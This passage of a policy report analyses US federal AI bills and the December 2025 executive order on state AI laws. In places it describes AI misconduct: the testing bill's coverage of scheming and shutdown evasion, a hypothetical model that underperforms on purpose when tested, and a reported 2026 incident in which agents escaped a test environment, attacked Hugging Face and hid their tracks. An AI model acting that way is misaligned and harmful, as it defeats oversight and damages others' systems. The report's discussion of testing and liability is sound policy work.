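The conservative campaign against the moratorium drew on support for states' rights and distrust of large technology firms. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". According to AP, much of this distrust went back to the pandemic, when conservatives thought social media companies were suppressing their speech. Supporters of the moratorium replied that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate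 commerce. That reply adequately answers the legal objection but does little to address voters' concern that the companies already have too much power.

The position of John Cornyn, the other senator from Texas, was less clear. He told The Texas Tribune that he had "been concerned" about what the provision would do to the broad AI law his state had just enacted. But he doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology. If he was right about Congress, a ten-year pause on state laws would probably have left hardly any AI rules in place during that time.

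Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to both men asking them to remove the provision. She said it would stop Texas from enforcing its new protections against AI-generated child pornography. Her fear had some basis, because the Senate drafters had dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws, as the Center for American Progress noted.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislatures run by both parties, urged all senators to reject the moratorium. The governors' letter probably mattered most, because the undecided senators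 were Republicans and most Republican governors had signed it.

The moratorium also put the bill at risk in the House, which had passed it by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back with the moratorium in it, and with so narrow a margin, Republican leaders had to take even one defection seriously. Greene was also one of the few people in the debate to mention what future models might do. According to AP, she wrote on X that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, so tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous".

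### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Blackburn was the obvious holdout for Cruz to approach. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, that protects performers' voices and likenesses from AI imitation. She had also spent years on bills to protect children online. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions for state laws in both areas.

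The amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), let states that took the new money still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. They could also enforce "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws not written specifically for AI. The amendment's examples included laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also listed the common law, the rules that judges develop in cases such as negligence suits. All of these laws had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems.

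Blackburn said she was pleased that the new text would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to PYMNTS. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary published that evening, argued that the text probably would not exempt those laws.

Arnold and Bullock's argument is clearest with the ELVIS Act, which falls almost entirely on AI companies because it is meant to stop AI imitation. A company could therefore argue that the act burdens AI disproportionately, and a judge might agree. The comma between the list and the condition suggests that the condition covers every item, not only the last one, the common law. They added that it would be odd to attach the condition to the common law alone, since that is the item least likely to burden AI in particular.

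The R Street Institute defended the deal, which halved the length of the moratorium, in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the amendment "simply adds a few specific mentions" of general laws that the pause would leave alone. Arnold and Bullock's reading is more convincing. The compromise widened the moratorium's reach in this respect, because the earlier text had exempted general laws without a burden test and the compromise exempted them only if they passed one. A state privacy law that covered all companies but affected facial recognition most might have been exempt under the earlier text and open to challenge under the compromise.

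Opposition grew within hours. A coalition of more than 130 organisations pointed out that many child safety laws respond to problems caused by algorithms, so "they burden AI systems by design". The Consumer Federation of America called the new version worse than the old. Both statements are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Several critics said that states would have to prove that their laws were not too burdensome. The amendment did not assign the burden of proof, although a court might well have put it on the state because the state would be relying on an exception.

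Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She warned that social media companies would use it against lawsuits that parents, school districts and states had brought over addictive products. This was plausible because the amendment's definition of an automated decision system arguably covers the software that picks a teenager's next video. The definition included any process based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Her warning that the amendment would block decades-old laws against robocalls was weaker, since a machine that only works through a list of phone numbers doesn't score or recommend anything.

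The compromise had no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. SB 53 targets frontier model developers, so California could hardly have argued that it was generally applicable. Neither Cruz nor Blackburn appears to have raised this issue.

### The collapse of the deal and the vote

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday night Blackburn called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025) reported that much of the criticism was about the burden test. The groups Blackburn was trying to protect had told her that the exceptions did not work.

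She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The two had held a discussion of the moratorium on June 18 with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Republican Susan Collins of Maine was among the senators who offered the amendment, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, and Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska later added her name.

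Cruz angrily told the Senate that President Trump had praised the agreement the night before. He said that "Communist China" hated it, as did Governor Newsom and groups that wanted "woke AI". "In this body, your word is your currency," he said, and complained that the other side had backed out of a deal that would have passed easily.

The compromise probably would not have passed easily. Cruz needed 50 votes and the vice president to break the tie. If all 47 Democrats opposed it, he could lose only three Republicans, and Hawley, Johnson and Paul were already holdouts. Collins or Murkowski would have been the fourth. He might still have won if cutting the term from ten years to five had satisfied one of the holdouts or attracted some Democrats.

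Without Blackburn's support, Cruz had little chance. He withdrew the compromise, said that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested that the Senate adopt her amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted. Blackburn thanked him for his work and argued that the states should keep their powers. She said Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law or her bills to protect artists from AI copies, and added, "But do you know who has passed it? It is our States." She asked for a recorded vote.

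The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an all-night series of votes on amendments. Blackburn's was the first amendment to succeed in at least 45 votes, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Because Cruz had withdrawn the five-year compromise, the Senate voted only on the ten-year version.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Two days earlier he had announced that he would not run again and said this gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". He was not talking about AI, but that freedom may explain why he was willing to vote alone.

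Cruz did not explain his vote on the floor. His remark about colleagues who would prefer not to vote is the best clue to his and the other supporters' thinking. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the amendment was going to pass whatever they did. A senator who voted against it would have gained nothing and given a future opponent an easy ad about siding with technology companies against children. The supporters also had a tax bill to pass, and dropping the moratorium removed one reason for members of either chamber to vote against it. The Senate passed the bill later that day, 51 to 50.

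### How much opposition was there?

Three days before the vote, both sides were still counting individual Republican votes. It is unlikely that several dozen senators changed their minds about state AI laws over a weekend, and public positions suggest a much closer split than the final tally. Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Paul, Collins and Murkowski had all opposed the moratorium or put their names to the amendment. With a united Democratic side, they would have made 53 votes, so the result might have been about 53 to 47 if every senator had followed their earlier position.

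Some of the senators who voted to remove the provision still wanted a national rule. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had said in May, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states" (AP, *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI*). Blackburn was open to preemption if federal protections came first. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), her office quoted her as saying that Congress should not block the states "until" it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell said after the vote that senators could now work together on a federal framework, but she did not say whether it should override state laws.

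The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to preemption. It blamed the defeat on careless drafting and on Cruz's efforts to fit the provision into a budget bill. This accounts for the margin but seems to explain too little of the defeat itself. Better drafting could have settled the argument about broadband money and perhaps the one about the ELVIS Act. It would not have satisfied the senators and governors who objected to blocking state laws while there were no federal rules, and a reconciliation bill could hardly have supplied those rules.

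The vote is better evidence of opposition to a moratorium than of opposition to preemption. In the summer of 2025, a pause on state laws without a federal standard to replace them could not win a simple majority, even though Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the White House lobbied for it. In December 2025, President Trump revived the idea of using broadband money as leverage, this time without Congress, by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold part of it from states with "onerous" AI laws. An estimated $21 billion was at stake, according to Lawfare.

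## Hawley's testing bill and Cruz's waiver bill of 2025

Ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Less than three weeks later, on September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing program. California's SB 53 became law the same day. Both Senate bills went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, and neither appears to have left it.

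Hawley wanted the government to find out what frontier models could do, while Cruz thought outdated federal rules were holding back new products. Neither bill has a clause overriding state AI laws.

### The testing program

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the Romney group's bill and SB 53. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A company counts as a developer if it builds, owns or substantially modifies a covered system, or takes steps to start training one.

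The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, and every developer would have to join. On request, a developer would also have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that failed to meet either requirement could not sell the model, release it or give outsiders access to it, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Developers would have to join whether or not they released a model, so the program would also cover models used only in-house.

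The department's testers would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Like the Romney plan, the bill covers weapons. It adds threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control, and it also covers "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition covers a system that disables its own shutdown mechanism, but also one that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for Spanish would arguably qualify. The list of incidents also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Such erosion depends on how thousands of employers use a model and is hard to measure in a laboratory.

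The department would give the developer a report on the model's risks and recommend ways to contain them. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that had cooperated could release its model even after a bad report. By contrast, the 2023 licensing framework and the Romney bill would both have let the government stop a release on safety grounds.

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the tests to supply evidence for permanent rules. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The program would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing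 or managing "artificial superintelligence". FedScoop noted that the senators proposed the bill while Trump was moving away from Biden's emphasis on safety.

### The waiver program

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends some of its rules for a company so that the company can try out a product under supervision. Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), S. 2750, would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set one up for AI within a year. Cruz said a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete", and Trump's AI Action Plan had endorsed the idea, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

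Any company that builds or uses AI could apply if it fell under federal jurisdiction and had, or soon would have, a business in the United States. It would identify the rules it wanted waived or modified and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. The science office's director could also apply on his own initiative, and any company could then seek to use a waiver he obtained.

The science office would have 14 days to send an application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the office could presume that the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the applicant could appeal to the office, whose director could approve the waiver over the agency's objection.

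A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement with the government and not fixed the breach. The program would end after 12 years.

Each year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend based on companies' experience without them. Congress could make the changes permanent by passing a joint resolution, which would go to the president like any other bill. Committees could hold the resolution for no more than ten legislative days, and senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up. The bill limits debate on the resolution to two hours in the House but sets no limit in the Senate, so opponents there could apparently still filibuster the resolution itself.

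Most of the safeguards are obligations on the company, which would have to sign an agreement on how it would reduce the risks, report any harm to consumers within 72 hours, and state publicly that its product was offered on a trial basis and might not work as intended. If it broke the agreement and didn't correct the problem within 30 days, the director could revoke the waiver. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for damages.

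Cruz's bill would allow waivers only of federal agency rules and guidance, not of acts of Congress or state law. The science office would share information with similar state programs and accept joint applications from companies seeking both federal and state relief, but each state would decide whether to relax its own rules. A company might argue that a state law frustrated the purpose of its federal waiver. That argument looks weak because, under the bill, a waiver would not affect any law it does not cover.

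### One company under both bills

Suppose both bills had become law and both programs were running. Larkfield, an invented San Francisco company, is about to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to sell the model to hospitals as an assistant for doctors and later train it further on patients' records.

Larkfield has to join the Energy Department's program as it prepares to train the model. The department asks for the weights and the training data, and Larkfield can't withhold them as trade secrets. If it refused for a month, it would owe at least $30 million. The department's testers then try to get around the model's safeguards and check whether it deceives its operators. They find that it sometimes performs worse on purpose when it suspects a test, and they recommend closer monitoring in their report. Larkfield may ignore the advice and start selling the model the next day.

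It needs no waiver from Cruz's program to do so, because in 2025 no federal agency required safety tests before a general-purpose model went on sale. But the federal health privacy rule generally forbids Larkfield to train its own model on identifiable patient records without the patients' permission, so it applies for a waiver. The same rule binds the hospitals, so they would probably need a waiver too.

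The application goes to the Department of Health and Human Services. The bill requires the department to weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill does not list loss of privacy among these risks, though the department may mention it in its written decision. Suppose the department refuses because a model trained on medical records might reveal them to strangers. If Larkfield appeals and promises to filter the model's answers, and the science office accepts this, the waiver takes effect once Larkfield signs the agreement. The process would take about eight months if the government used all the time the bill allows, not counting the time Larkfield needed to write its appeal.

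Larkfield could then use the records for up to ten years. Patients would keep any existing right to sue, but the federal privacy rule has never given them one, so they could sue only under other laws. The waiver would not affect California's own medical privacy law, so Larkfield might be able to use records from some other states but not its own.

The waiver would not exempt Larkfield from the safety tests either, because Congress itself would have required them. But if the Energy Department wrote detailed rules on how to run the tests, Larkfield could apply to have those rules waived, and the science office could overrule the department.

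### Could the Energy Department do the testing?

The department's nuclear work makes it well placed to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but consumer software and labor markets are much further from its usual work. It would have to compete with frontier developers to hire people who can test their models, and the bill provides no new money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog commentary, pointed this out and also objected to the program's likely growth. The bill doesn't let the department regulate developers, but the blog called its information demands and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to want regulation to follow, since their bill orders the department to recommend some.

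The bill doesn't define "participate", and how much delay it would cause depends on what the word means. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* took it to mean that developers must submit their models for testing before releasing them. On that reading, a slow department could hold up a release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, whereas the Romney bill gave its office 90 days for each review. If developers only have to enrol and answer requests, the bill would cause little delay, but they could release models before anyone had tested them.

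The bill also does not delay the start of its ban on deployment, although the department gets 90 days to create the program. Read literally, it would forbid companies to offer covered models, including those already on sale, until the program existed. A committee could fix both problems by adding a few lines to postpone the ban and set a deadline for tests.

The bill also doesn't specify how the department should protect the weights it collects. A federal store of every leading company's weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The department guards nuclear designs, which is somewhat reassuring, but the bill should require comparable security for the weights.

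### Would the waivers weaken consumer protection?

Cruz's best argument is that agencies wrote many of their rules before modern AI existed. A rule that assumes a human operator may block a machine that does the job more safely, and a trial can show whether the rule is still useful. In *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, the chip designer Arm said a transparent waiver process would reduce "uncertainty that slows innovation".

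The waivers would risk removing consumer protections before anyone knew whether consumers needed them. Cruz replied, in remarks quoted by IAPP, that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". The second claim holds for acts of Congress and for the law that judges make in negligence or contract cases, but it can't hold for the waived rules, because a waiver exists to let a company do something that a federal rule forbids.

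The bill also defines "risk of economic damage" narrowly, as likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A customer's losses from a ruinous investment recommended by an AI adviser might not count, although the agency could still object if the advice was deceptive. The bill refers to testing products "on a limited basis" but does not cap the number of customers, so a company could offer a product nationwide under a waiver renewed for ten years.

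A president's appointees could also use waivers to reward friendly companies. The science office is part of the White House, and its director could overrule the agency that knows the subject. If an agency refused a waiver that the director himself had requested, he would also decide the appeal. As a safeguard, Cruz's bill would require the office to publish its criteria for judging risks and give Congress a yearly report naming every company with a waiver. This would help journalists and rival companies spot favoritism, but mostly after the fact. The bill's list of decisions that people can challenge in court omits the director's reversal of an agency, though a court might agree to review it anyway.

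Congress could meet much of this criticism with a simple change, letting the science office speed up a slow agency but not overrule one that has given reasons for refusing.

### Hawley's liability and chatbot bills

After Cruz blocked his Section 230 bill in 2023, Hawley tried again to let people sue over AI. On the same day as the testing bill, he and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them bring federal claims. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

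A plaintiff could claim, for example, that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the act as a safety net of minimal protection that would override state law only where the two conflict.

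The law firm Barnes & Thornburg doubts that product liability fits AI well. A toy car's defect is usually there when it leaves the factory, but an AI system may keep changing after the sale. It may also be hard to prove that an AI system's answer caused an injury. This would be hardest where a person acted on a chatbot's advice, and easier where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, caused the damage directly. The firm also reports complaints that the bill's standards are vague and might stifle innovation.

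In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate bill on training data, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. Townhall reported that it would let people sue companies that used their personal data or copyrighted works without clear consent.

Hawley made the most progress on protecting children from chatbots. His GUARD Act (S. 3062) would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to hurt themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. In *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley told Fox News that the industry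 had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* noted that civil liberties and privacy groups had criticised the bill's language as too broad. The original version, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would have made companies freeze every existing chatbot account until the user proved their age with government identification or another reliable method, so adults would have had to give up some privacy too. The committee replaced that text before sending the bill to the full Senate. By then the bill had 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans.

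### Hawley's position in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that about 1,200 agents tried to steal data and cover their tracks. Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

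That month he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The incident strengthened their case for testing models before release, because the agents did their damage during a test. Speaker Mike Johnson nevertheless signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

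On September 29 Hawley announced another bill, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day he held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee that he also chairs. He argued that an AI agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they are reckless and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. Altman declined an invitation to testify. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company wanted to work with Hawley on a law that "materially raises the safety bar" (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

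The other Republicans at the hearing gave Hawley little support. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to stay ahead of China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting. The Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. By then Hawley was closer to the Democrats on frontier AI than to most of his own party.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the new bill by October 1. According to 葉, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. People who use an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions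 and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. State attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

The bill addresses a problem with the intent standard in hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the standard was written with human culprits in mind. Another witness described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. Prosecutors can already charge that attacker, but in the Hugging Face case they would struggle to find anyone who had intended the break-in.

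Most frontier models can hack to some degree and their developers know it, so a case against a developer would usually depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. That is roughly the test for negligence, which is common in civil suits but a low standard for sending someone to prison, so the civil half of the bill is easier to defend. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful.

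The testing bill and the liability bill would work better together. If the Energy Department warned that a model could break into computers and the developer released it anyway, the developer could hardly claim not to have known. The warning would give the developer a reason to fix the model, even though the department couldn't block the release. But some of the tests would be classified, so their results might be hard to use in court.

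### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referred to Judiciary, July 21, 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) | Cruz | Referred to Commerce, September 10, 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin, Hawley | Introduced September 29, 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referred to Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
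| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Placed on the Senate calendar, May 11, 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |

In mid-2026, bill trackers still showed no action on the three bills after their referral to committee. The testing and waiver bills had gone to Commerce (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*; Congress Docket, *SANDBOX Act*) and the data bill to Judiciary (wtfvote.us, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*). Cruz does not appear to have held a markup even for his own bill, which had no cosponsors when he introduced it. In 2026 he was also taking part in talks on a broader AI law.

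None of the six bills appears to have had a floor vote. The GUARD Act is the closest to one because it has cleared its committee with no votes against it.

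## The defence bill attempt and the December 2025 executive order

Four months after the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, House Republican leaders considered adding one to the annual defence bill, but backed away in early December 2025. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to counter state AI laws with lawsuits, funding conditions and federal standards. A year later, no court appears to have struck down a state AI law on the grounds listed in the order, and no state appears to have lost broadband money because of such a law.

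### The defence bill

In November, Trump said that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes, according to Fox News. The defence bill looked like a good way to get one. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, so House Republicans could have combined preemption with federal duties for AI companies, which would have met the main objection to the summer's moratorium.

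They do not appear to have offered any such duties or published any text, so other members had little to judge from except the version the Senate had just rejected.

Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson had fought that version and opposed this one too, but they wanted different things from Congress. Hawley told Fox News that he agreed with calls for a single standard and that "we can start by banning chat bots for minors". Blackburn's spokesperson said she wanted a federal framework to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives". Johnson doubted that Congress could write a good law and distrusted the experts advising it because they had "vested interests". Strong federal rules might have won over Hawley and Blackburn, but probably not Johnson.

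Thune, the majority leader, called the moratorium "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that would work but preserve states' rights. His remark is the best public evidence of why the leaders left the moratorium out. With three Republicans opposed, the other 50 would have needed ten votes from the Democratic side, and Markey and Warren were urging Democrats not to provide them. Cruz said talks were continuing, "but it is the White House that is driving".

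### What Trump ordered

The White House had reportedly drafted an executive order while the defence bill was still under discussion. Cruz stood beside Trump at the signing of the final version, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order lists three objections to state AI laws: they form a patchwork, which is hardest on start-ups; some force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some regulate business outside the state. It names only one such law, Colorado's from 2024. Trump presented the order as a stopgap until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

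The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure provision matters most for frontier AI, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws.

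By the same date, the Commerce Department had to announce that states with listed laws could not receive "non-deployment" money from the BEAD broadband program. This money, left over after states had paid for building their networks, came to about $21 billion nationwide, some 40 times the $500 million covered by the conditions in the Senate's last moratorium text. Trump also told other agencies to look into similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an offending law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received a grant.

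The order also gave tasks to two independent commissions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other networks, would have 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC had until March 11 to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

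Finally, the order directed two White House advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The proposal had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and other AI computing infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI. The exemption for data centers did not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the proposal could still override some state permitting rules.

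These exceptions limited only the proposal to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from challenging a child safety law in court, although the law firm ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), described child safety as exempt from "federal preemption efforts" in general.

### Could the order override state law?

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) collects his objections. Butler was right that the order itself could not do so, because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. ZwillGen accordingly advised companies that state AI laws remained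 enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

The order could still have an effect through the courts and agencies. The task force may choose to challenge a state law because the law conflicts with Trump's policy, but to win, it has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

The argument about interstate commerce rests on the same worry as Cruz's case for the moratorium, that one strict state could set the rules for the whole country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. Courts can still strike down a state law if it favors local businesses, or perhaps if its burden on commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. SB 53 hardly favors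 local businesses, since several of the companies it regulates are Californian.

The free speech argument is more promising for the administration. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could compare that law to SB 53, which also makes companies publish their policies. California could answer that SB 53 covers how companies prevent disasters, which is much closer to an ordinary safety disclosure than to an opinion on a political controversy. Courts generally let governments require factual disclosures from businesses.

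The claim that existing federal regulations preempt state laws on frontier AI is the weakest of the three. Hardly any federal regulations covered frontier models, so state laws had little to conflict with, and Trump had cancelled the reporting rules in Biden's order.

#### Money and agency statements

The Commerce Department can attach a condition to broadband grants only if Congress gave it that power. The 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention AI. The administration can argue that the department oversees how states use leftover money, and that conflicting AI rules would hurt services that depend on fast internet. Trump required the department's notice to explain how such rules threaten BEAD's mission. The link seems weak, since requiring an AI laboratory to report incidents has almost no bearing on laying cable in a rural county. The Senate had also just refused to tie BEAD money to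 state AI laws. Courts give failed bills limited weight, but the vote makes it harder to argue that Congress had already granted this power.

The administration has a stronger answer to the charge of coercion, because leftover broadband money is a small part of most state budgets and a state could afford to refuse it.

An FCC standard could preempt state law if the commission had authority over AI models, but the Communications Act covers communications by wire and radio. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular traffic. The court reasoned that the commission could not override state rules in a field it had said it lacked the power to regulate. A disclosure standard for AI developers would probably face a similar challenge.

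The FTC's task relied on an unusual theory that a company might deceive its customers, and so break federal law, by following a state law that forces it to change a model's accurate answers. This could happen in principle, but a company that told its customers about the change would have a good defence against a charge of deception, and could then obey both laws.

On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed the law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That may be too broad, because a formal federal regulation can override state law if Congress authorised the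 agency to write it. But a policy statement can't override state law, and a judge would be free to ignore it.

### The missed deadlines

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, with members from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and other parts of the Department of Justice, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Jung noted that creating the task force met the only one of the order's early deadlines that any agency met.

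| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | March 11 | Still unpublished in late June |
| Notice on BEAD money | March 11 | Partial notice on September 3 |
| FTC policy statement | March 11 | Draft published for comment July 1 |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |
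| Proposal to Congress | None | Published March 20 |

The missing list delayed much of the rest of the order. The FCC's deadline depended on it, as did the decision about which states could lose broadband money. In March the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify targets first, according to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026).

### The Colorado suit

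The AI company xAI brought the first case on April 9, when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, claiming that the state's 2024 AI law violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

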